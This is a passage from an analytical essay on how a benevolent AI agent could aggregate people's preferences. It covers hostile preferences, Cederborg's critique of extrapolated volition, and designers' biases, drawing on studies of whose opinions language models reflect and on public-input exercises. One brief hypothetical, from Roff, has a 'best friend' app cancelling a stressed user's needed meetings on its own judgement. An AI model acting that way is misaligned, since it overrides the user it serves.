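Ignoring all external preferences would also go too far. A father's wish for his daughter to recover from illness is an external preference, and so is a stranger's wish for a famine to end. If animals had no standing of their own, excluding external preferences would also remove any protection they could get from people's concern for them.

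### Hostile preferences

Suppose Ben resents Chloe, and seeing her get the study room would add 5 points to his dissatisfaction. The totals become 17 for concerts, 18 for the study room and 16 for the market, so the market wins. Chloe's dissatisfaction rises from 0 to 5 because Ben dislikes her.

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded from his sum of utilities any preferences that, like Ben's, come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, he argued, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. This excludes Ben's malice from the moral community without excluding Ben himself. With his 5 points removed, the study room wins again.

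The obvious objection is that discarding immoral preferences relies on an unstated moral theory. Harsanyi's theorem concerns people's preferences whatever their motives. If the agent can discard some of them as immoral, a moral standard helps decide what preferences alone were supposed to decide. The standard must also be quite detailed. A person who wants a burglar jailed may be moved by malice or by justice, and what looks like envy of a rich neighbour may be a fair complaint about how he got rich.

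The objection is right that a moral theory is involved, but counting people's preferences was already a moral choice. Anyone who builds an agent to benefit people has accepted something like Harsanyi's premise of goodwill. Telling hostile motives from legitimate ones remains difficult, and an agent that infers preferences from behaviour will often be unable to do it.

One could avoid the problem by counting hostile preferences and relying on the victim's suffering to outweigh them. This should work against most individual sadists, but it fails when a large enough crowd enjoys a public execution, because many small pleasures add up, like the disappointments of the television viewers in Scanlon's example. Pumo instead gives extremely destructive aims negative value, so that they count against satisfying the person who holds them. That seems excessive for Ben, whose grudge gives the agent no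 reason to make him worse off.

### When a group wants some of its members hurt

Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that an AI can do exactly what a group wants and still be terrible for the individuals in it. In his first example, 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any AI that always chooses an option that beats every other in a majority vote would hurt them that much. So would Nash learning from human feedback, since it aims for responses that no other response can beat.

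Ordinary politics has checks that make this unlikely. A majority with only a weak preference for persecuting a minority would not risk a civil war over it, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk. The total rule protects the minority better. If 51 of every 100 people would each gain 1 point from the persecution and the other 49 would each lose 100, the harm adds up to 4,900 points and the gain to only 51.

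Adding up scores can also go wrong, because some ways of rescaling them give a fanatic too much influence. Cederborg considers rescaling each person's scores to have the same standard deviation across all possible outcomes. Suppose there are $N$ outcomes, and a fanatic gives 1 to a single one and 0 to all the rest. His scores have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so dividing by it puts his favourite about $\sqrt{N}$ above every other outcome. An ordinary person who gives 1 to half the outcomes and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of ½, so the gap between the two halves becomes 2. The fanatic can therefore outvote about $\sqrt{N}/2$ ordinary people. With $10^{21}$ possible outcomes, that is nearly 16 billion people, about twice the number alive. Scaling everyone's scores from 0 to 1 instead would limit him to the influence of one person.

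Cederborg is best known for identifying a flaw in a version of extrapolated volition in which delegates, one for each person, negotiate over what the AI should do. The delegates bargain as if the AI would follow one randomly chosen person if they failed to agree, a rule meant to stop majorities from ignoring minorities. This kind of lottery discourages people from exaggerating their preferences, but it also rewards those who want others harmed.

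Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% agree on a future that each of them values at 1. They value getting nothing at 0, and hell at −100. The lottery is then worth

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

to each of them. They would do better to accept nothing and let the 1% decide the entire future, in return for not being sent to hell. If hell were worth −1,000, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and they would even accept a certain punishment worth −9. People who want to inflict worse harm therefore gain more power.

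Cederborg first described the problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), and a reader pointed out that it would arise even in a group of five with one sadist. The lottery would be worthless to the other four if the harm were only four times as bad as their preferred outcome was good. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added in 2023 and agreed that it was more than enough reason not to use the random lottery as a starting point.

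The flaw depends on harm being much worse than benefits are good. If hell were worth −1, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to the 99%, and the fanatics could demand very little. Fanatics may also be rare, and some might change their minds if they knew more. Both possibilities make the scenario less likely, but people's safety would still depend on facts about human psychology that nobody has established.

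Simple repairs also fail. Removing the lottery brings back the problem of the 51%. Cederborg also considers allowing only actions that make nobody worse off, but with billions of people, every option, including doing nothing, would make somebody worse off.

### Influence over preferences about oneself

Cederborg thinks these failures happen because the AI adopts preferences about a person without giving that person meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. He illustrates this with a man who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any view about autonomy. An AI can't both do what the group wants and give the man meaningful influence over preferences about himself, because the first requires changing him and the second requires leaving him alone.

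The total rule would change him too, since billions of equally strong wishes outweigh his one. Cederborg explains why this is unsurprising by comparing a group and its members to a person and their cells. Someone who wanted to upload their mind to a computer might not want their cells to survive, and an AI that let the cells die would not have misunderstood that person. In the same way, an AI can correctly carry out a group's wishes and still harm its members.

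Real groups may differ from the one in the knuckle-cracking case. Most people have views about autonomy, and a group whose members value their own privacy may want an AI that protects everyone's. This weakens the case as a prediction, but the protection would last only as long as enough people wanted it.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes to fix this by filtering preferences before the delegates negotiate. The AI would count a preference about a person only if the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. The fanatics would then have nothing to threaten with, because their wish for others to suffer would not count. Unlike Harsanyi's rule, this filter lets the person concerned decide whether most preferences about them count, so the AI doesn't need a complete theory of which motives are antisocial.

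The exception for well-being is a weak point, because persecutors often claim to act for their victims' good. Someone who believes that torture saves heretics' souls may sincerely care about them, and the AI would need its own view of well-being to exclude his wish. The filter also lets a thief block other people's wish to see him jailed, although their wish not to be robbed would still count because it concerns them. In Sen's example, the filter would leave the libertine with the book, although both men would prefer that the prude read it.

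Cederborg thinks this kind of influence is necessary for safety but far from sufficient. It protects people from preferences about them, but much of the harm people do to each other does not come from such preferences. Ana wants concerts because she likes music, and she has no view about Chloe. The filter would not change Ana's preference, and concerts would still leave Chloe with a dissatisfaction of 9.

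## Whether the designers' biases determine the problem

Suppose Ana designs the agent for the hall, and she wants concerts. If she leaves Dev off the list because he lives outside the town, concerts have the lowest total. If she keeps him on it but divides each resident's scores by that resident's highest score, concerts still have the lowest total. She could defend either decision in public without mentioning that she loves music.

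People draw at least three conclusions from cases like this and often fail to distinguish them. The weak claim is that designers' biases influence an AI's conclusions about what is good for people. The middle claim is that designers must decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them before the system starts, so the designers' views always influence the system. The strong claim is that no problem of benevolence exists independently of what the people who framed it happen to care about.

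Evidence for the weak claim may not support the strong one. If a survey shows that a chatbot favours graduates' opinions, its developer can try to correct the bias, but correction makes sense only if there is something for the chatbot to get right.

### Why designers cannot hand the decisions over

Baum defends the middle claim. He has in mind designers who want an AI to follow society's combined ethical views so that they don't have to choose an ethical theory themselves. His argument has four steps:

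1. Society has no single combined view. It has many, depending on the choice of standing, measurement and aggregation.
2. An AI would behave very differently under different combined views, and under some of them the results could be catastrophic.
3. The AI cannot work out a combined view until it has a list of people, a way of measuring their views and a rule for combining them.
4. Someone must therefore supply all three in advance, and supplying them is an ethical decision.

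The usual reply is to let the AI figure it out. A capable machine could review the list and the rule it started with, and improve them. Baum answers that the machine would have to carry out this review by some procedure, and that the designers' first decisions determine the procedure. (Voting on who may vote runs into the same circle.)

The reply would succeed if every reasonable starting point led to the same result. Baum mentions the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that superintelligent beings would all tend towards one set of values. They might, but nobody can count on it in advance. In the hall example, different starting points lead to different results, because each list of residents leads to the use that suits the people on it.

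Baum's argument that designers must make the decisions seems sound, but they need not make them in their own favour. Ana could take the list from the electoral roll, or let a citizens' assembly draw it up. She would still be responsible for choosing that method, but it might well give her the study room. Baum accepts that following society's views can reduce how much designers impose their own. His argument does not measure the size of that reduction, which matters a great deal in practice.

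Baum also examines the reasons for wanting an AI to follow society's views. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another is that designers would rather not deal with ethics. He thinks this reason fails completely, since they have to deal with ethics anyway. The third is that a crowd tends to reach better results than one person.

He finds a tension between the procedural reason and the appeal to a wise crowd. The claim that a thousand residents would choose a better use for the hall than Ana would alone requires a standard for "better". If that standard were the residents' own judgement, the argument would be circular. So it must come from an ethical view that someone chose beforehand, such as the view that less dissatisfaction is better. But the procedural reason was meant to avoid imposing such a view.

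A designer can consistently hold both reasons despite the tension. She may think it fair to ask everyone and also expect the answer to be good by her own standard. She has a problem only when the crowd's answer is fair but bad by that standard. She then has to decide which reason matters more, and she cannot leave that decision to the crowd.

### Whose opinions the models reflect

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues tested whose opinions language models reflect. They put about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. All the models reflected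 the views of widowed people and people over 65 poorly.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries in work published in 2024. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes reflected stereotypes.

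Multiple-choice tests may poorly predict how a model responds to users. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave different answers to political questions when allowed to write freely instead of picking an option.

More recent work makes it harder to name one group that language models favour. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgements in content moderation with those of people from ten demographic groups. On the one dataset that allowed this comparison, different models were closest to different groups. But models may share a narrow range of views. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less than the people's.

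The people who supply the training feedback are not a cross-section of humanity. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way and released in 2022. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, so the researchers' views shaped the data too.

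Baum notes that AI research is heavily skewed towards men of certain backgrounds. In 2021, women received about 21% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. Such figures show who was in a position to influence AI systems, but not whether or how the imbalance affected those systems.

### How much the choice of raters changes

Ali and colleagues measured that difference by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filter, so some of the answers were offensive. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

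Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings, varying whose ratings they used, the rating scale, and what they did when raters disagreed. These choices correspond closely to standing, measurement and aggregation, so the study gives a rough idea of how much each matters.

| Decision | Training data compared | Extra reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
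| Standing | Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Measurement | Five-point scale instead of a two-way choice | 0.044 |
| Aggregation | Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |

For comparison, training on every rating with the five-point scale lowered the toxicity score by 0.242. Replacing disagreement with a majority vote therefore made more than twice as much difference as replacing women's ratings with men's. The majority vote seems to have reduced toxicity less mostly because it discards dissent, not because it leaves fewer ratings to train on. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating did.

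This evidence supports both the weak and the middle claims. A developer who recruited a perfectly balanced set of raters would still change the model's behaviour by choosing how to combine their ratings.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. That conclusion depends on their decision to have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but someone who thought its standard of toxicity too strict could consider the same results a change for the worse.

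Members of the same demographic group also often disagree. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual people would rate texts. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), that model did better than models given only the text, but the demographic information did not improve its predictions. Knowing that a rater is a woman in her fifties apparently does little to help predict how she will rate a text.

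On some subjects the choice of raters may hardly matter. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements on which of two actions was preferable, with ten for each scenario. Raters chose actions showing a given trait at consistent rates across the demographic groups recorded. But most raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the result is weak evidence about people elsewhere.

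The weak claim is therefore true of some subjects, especially contested ones such as gender, but not equally of all. We can't tell from either result whether the raters were right.

### Is there a problem apart from what its framers care about?

Much of the strong claim's appeal comes from confusion about the word "values". In a 2017 essay for the politics blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff describes asking people in the AI community what they meant by a "value-aligned" AI. They typically answered that it would follow the user's values, meaning the user's preferences. Roff objects that what matters to one person may differ from what is objectively valuable, such as a right or a duty. Someone who rejects objective values could appeal to a community's values instead, but would then have to say which community and why.

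Roff's example is an app designed to be its user's best friend. It might notice that the user is stressed and cancel all her meetings, including ones she needs to attend. If the user disliked other people, it might learn to act on that dislike. Roff also argues that designers exercise power when they decide whose preferences a system includes and whose it hides, and that this choice is moral and political. She points to algorithms already used in criminal sentencing, housing applications and job interviews.

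Roff thinks a value-aligned AI would need to understand rights and obligations, and sometimes refuse its user. She does not claim that "benevolence" is just a name for what designers like, though one could suspect this when a field has not defined its central word and its members decide whose preferences are visible. The stronger claim would also weaken her criticism. If only what the designers cared about counted, designers who ignored poor tenants would be making no mistake, and Roff would merely care about different people.

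A more philosophical argument for the strong claim is that "human values" is indexical, meaning that, like "I" or "here", it refers to different things depending on who uses it. Each speaker gives the phrase content from their own values and those of people they know, even though it sounds like the name of one thing. If another species had invented computers first, its researchers would be trying to align machines with that species' values. On this view, "benevolent" means something like "good by our standards", so the problem depends on who "we" are.

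Even if this is right, it does not make the question empty. "It is raining here" depends on where the speaker is, but she can still be wrong about the rain. A model by Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, makes the dependence on a group explicit. They define misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population have incompatible goals. If all the different goals exclude each other, it is

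$$\frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,|A_g|\,|A_{g'}|}{|A|\,(|A|-1)},$$

where $A$ is the population, which can include machines, and $A_g$ is the set of members with goal $g$.

Suppose the agent aims for the study room, which is also Chloe and Dev's favourite of the available uses, while Ana and Ben want concerts. Misalignment is then 0 among the agent, Chloe and Dev; 2/3 among the agent, Ana and Ben; and 0.6 among all five. Anyone can check these figures, and they are consistent because each covers a different population. The question of whether the agent is aligned has a definite answer, but only once someone names the population.

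Disagreement is harder for the indexical view to explain. When Ana calls the agent benevolent and Dev denies it, they seem to contradict each other. But if each meant only "good by my standards", both could be right, just as "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" can both be true when different people say them. A defender can reply that their disagreement is a conflict between what they want to happen. Philosophers have not settled whether this reply succeeds. Still, Dev can argue with Ana by pointing to facts she has overlooked, such as how far the drums carry, and she may change her mind.

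A biased origin can also make an answer unreliable without making the question meaningless. From 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration advised drug companies to run early trials without women who could become pregnant, which made the evidence about doses less reliable for women. But there was still a right dose for a woman, and researchers could find it by including women in later trials.

The comparison fits only part of the problem of benevolence. How dissatisfied concerts would make Chloe is a fact about her, whoever designs the agent. Whether her dissatisfaction ought to matter may not be that kind of fact, so the strong claim could be right about it. But if it is, it also applies to every other moral question, including whether bias is wrong. It would then give us no special reason to dismiss the problem of benevolent AI, and critics of the designers could appeal only to their own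 concerns.

If designers frame a problem in a biased way, that is a good reason to check their first answer again, especially with people they left out, but their bias doesn't show that the problem isn't real.

### Whether choosing dissatisfaction is itself a bias

Designers can be neutral between concerts and study rooms and still favour a particular theory of what matters. Someone who cared most about rights, virtue or flourishing would not start by measuring dissatisfaction.

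Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences are not a neutral starting point. A person could compare infinitely many pairs of outcomes, so whoever asks about preferences has to pick a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, an interviewer could ask whether she would choose telling the truth over being kind, or whether she would keep a promise under pressure. The interviewer must already understand integrity to know that these questions would reveal it. A ranking also leaves out the reasons for a person's preferences. Someone who puts career before relationships gives the same ranking whether she does so out of ambition or because of social pressure.

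The form for the hall has similar gaps, because residents can use it only to score some outcomes. Suppose the council had promised Chloe the study room. Many people who take rights seriously would say that the council should keep its promise even if concerts led to less total dissatisfaction. The agent could count Chloe's wish to see the promise kept, but only as a few more points on her side, which enough music lovers could outweigh.

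Baum describes an extreme form of this difficulty. Some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything else. One person may think excessive pollution should always be forbidden, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. Measuring the strength of these views might give two opposing infinite numbers. Designers could set a maximum strength, but this would misrepresent what both people believe.

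So choosing to minimise dissatisfaction is a substantive moral decision, and it may come more easily to people trained in economics or computer science because it gives them a number to minimise. But it limits the designers' influence in one respect, because Chloe's score does not depend on whether they approve of studying. An agent that promoted virtue or flourishing would need an account of what those are, which the designers would usually have to supply.

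Edelman and colleagues try to avoid this by not committing to any one vision of flourishing. They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent why people care about things and how their values fit together. These models would distinguish real values, such as love and responsibility, from passing fads and addictions. That would help with the person under social pressure, but someone would still have to decide which values count as real.

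The designers' choice to minimise dissatisfaction is a bias if they made it because dissatisfaction was easy to compute, or because they expected the goal to favour people like them. The choice is harder to call a bias if they can defend it to people who prefer another goal, and would keep it when it gave results they disliked.

### Manipulating the combined view

Ana's trick with the list is one of several that Baum (2024) warns about in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters society's combined values to suit the person acting. Designers can manipulate how a system makes each of its three basic decisions, and other people can interfere once it is running.

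| Decision | Manipulation by designers | Manipulation once the system is running |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Counting only allies | Killing rivals or keeping them from taking part |
| Measurement | Asking loaded questions | Forcing rivals to assimilate, or spreading disinformation |
| Aggregation | Grouping people to favour one side | None listed, because Baum treats any change to the rule as a change of design |

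Suppose nine residents vote, five for the study room and four for concerts. A designer could divide them into three districts of three, put two concert lovers in each of two districts, and give each district one vote. Concerts would win by two districts to one. Political parties gain seats the same way when they redraw electoral boundaries.

Even simple interference can work. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. A small group taught it to produce obscenities by writing to it repeatedly. Baum points out that counting each person once might have given a better result.

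A powerful AI could give people far worse incentives. Baum imagines one country investing in AI while another invests in weapons. The first builds an advanced system that follows the combined values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the system adopts the second country's values. Counting everyone now alive also rewards past violence, because the victims' values then carry less weight. Without the genocide of Indigenous peoples in the Americas, more people alive today would hold Indigenous values, which Baum says tend to give more weight to nature and future generations.

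A ban on all influence would also rule out teaching ethics, so designers need a standard for acceptable influence. They cannot get it from society's combined values, because manipulation would change those values. As Baum notes, counting everyone alive equally does not by itself make killing wrong, so the objection to killing has to come from the law or another ethical theory.

This adds another decision to those that designers must make in advance, so it strengthens the middle claim. It also suggests a practical test for any remedy: whether someone like Ana could use it to make concerts look like the public's choice, much as authoritarian governments use sham elections to claim public support.

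### Asking the public

The most direct remedy for designers' bias is to ask other people. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They turned the most widely supported principles into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias in nine categories than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well in tests of language and mathematics.

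OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a language model that applied the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

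A researcher and a reasoning model each turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. The public's views did change the rules, but only where OpenAI's internal reviewers agreed. The reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility.

The 80% figure may overstate how much the public agrees with the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, and says this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The company also did not check its final proposals with the participants.

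Public input is a reasonable answer to the weak claim because it can reveal where developers' views are unusual, but it does not answer the middle claim. OpenAI included only people who could read English, chose the prompts and the four responses, and focused on preferences that participants shared. In effect, it decided whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them before asking anyone. OpenAI disclosed most of these limits in its report, which makes it easier for others to propose different choices.

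Simulating the public would be cheaper than consulting it, but evidence suggests that language models do this poorly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested whether they could reproduce demographic groups' answers to American surveys. Replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the changes did not reliably bring them closer to the group's real answers. The effect was weakest for race. Developers who relied on such simulations would mostly learn how the model itself tends to answer.

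### Publishing the rules

AI companies also publish documents that set out whom their models should obey. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order of authority in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's platform rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build on the model, then the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that the others can override.

This order settles whose instructions prevail, not whose interests count. A bystander gives no instructions, but platform rules can still protect her, such as the rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models draws the distinction explicitly. Claude acts on the instructions of Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and its users, but it should also give weight to the interests of other people, such as third parties in a conversation.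 Neither company gives a formula for weighing one person's interests against another's, so much of the weighing is left to the model's judgement.

OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that publishing explicit rules gives more people something concrete to examine and question. This partly answers the middle claim, because the designers still make the decisions but other people can find out what they decided and object. In OpenAI's public exercise, however, rules higher in the order of authority were less likely to change, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

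### Choosing without knowing one's place

Another way to limit self-interest is to make people choose rules without knowing how they will be affected. Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested it in five experiments with 2,508 participants. In one, each participant played a game in which a group harvested wood and some players started with better land. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would raise the group's total harvest or help the players with poor land. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than those who did.

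If Ana did not know which of the four residents she was, her taste for concerts would not help her choose. Her expected dissatisfaction would be 4.25 with concerts, 4 with the market and 3.25 with the study room. She would choose the study room if she cared only about expected dissatisfaction, but if she were very cautious she would choose the market, because her dissatisfaction there could not exceed 5.

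The veil is therefore a good answer to the weak claim when the bias comes from self-interest. It is less effective against sincere moral views, because people keep those behind the veil. It does not answer the middle claim, because someone still has to decide which people each person might turn out to be. If Ana could not turn out to be Dev, concerts minimise her expected dissatisfaction.

### Spreading weight over several moral views

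Designers who are unsure which moral theory is right can give some weight to each. Suppose they give the total rule a weight of 40%, and the worst-off rule and the sum of squares 30% each. The total rule favours the study room, while the other two favour the market. An agent that follows the rule with the most weight chooses the study room, but one that adds up the weights behind each option chooses the market, by 60% to 40%.

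The agent could instead take the difference between two uses' scores under each rule and add up these differences. It would then have to compare 3 points under the total rule with 7 points under the sum of squares, and neither rule specifies how to convert one kind of point into the other. The problem resembles comparing Ana's points with Chloe's.

Spreading weight across theories reduces the harm from any one mistaken theory, so it helps against the weak claim. It could also give rights or flourishing some influence over an agent that otherwise minimised dissatisfaction. The designers would still choose the theories, the weights and the way of combining them, so the middle claim still holds. Spreading weight doesn't answer the strong claim either, because someone who thinks each theory merely expresses its supporters' concerns would think the same of a weighted mixture.

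### Oversight from outside

Designers can introduce biases even when they try to avoid them. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer who leaves race out of the data for a system that screens job applicants. The system learns to infer race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias in past hiring. An outside auditor could catch this by checking how applicants of different races fared. Ali and colleagues recommend regular audits that also examine which groups dominate the training data and which methods suppress minority views.

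Audits of this kind deal with the weak claim. Oversight can respond to the middle claim only if the overseers can change the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, whom Kierans and colleagues quote, argued in 2023 that no group of experts should decide alone which values a safe AI should follow. Giving other people a share in the decision makes the result depend less on one group's judgement, though it still depends on human judgement.

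Overseers have their own interests. Baum warns that a state with a heavily biased democracy might build the same bias into an AI, and that a company left to itself might favour its shareholders. Several overseers who answer to different people would be harder for one group to control than a single overseer, but they might take longer to decide.

Even a fairly weak overseer could make Ana's task harder. Before she chose a method, it could require her to publish the results for the hall with and without Dev, with original and rescaled scores, and under each aggregation rule. She might still leave Dev out, but she would have to justify it to people who could see that his score changed the result.
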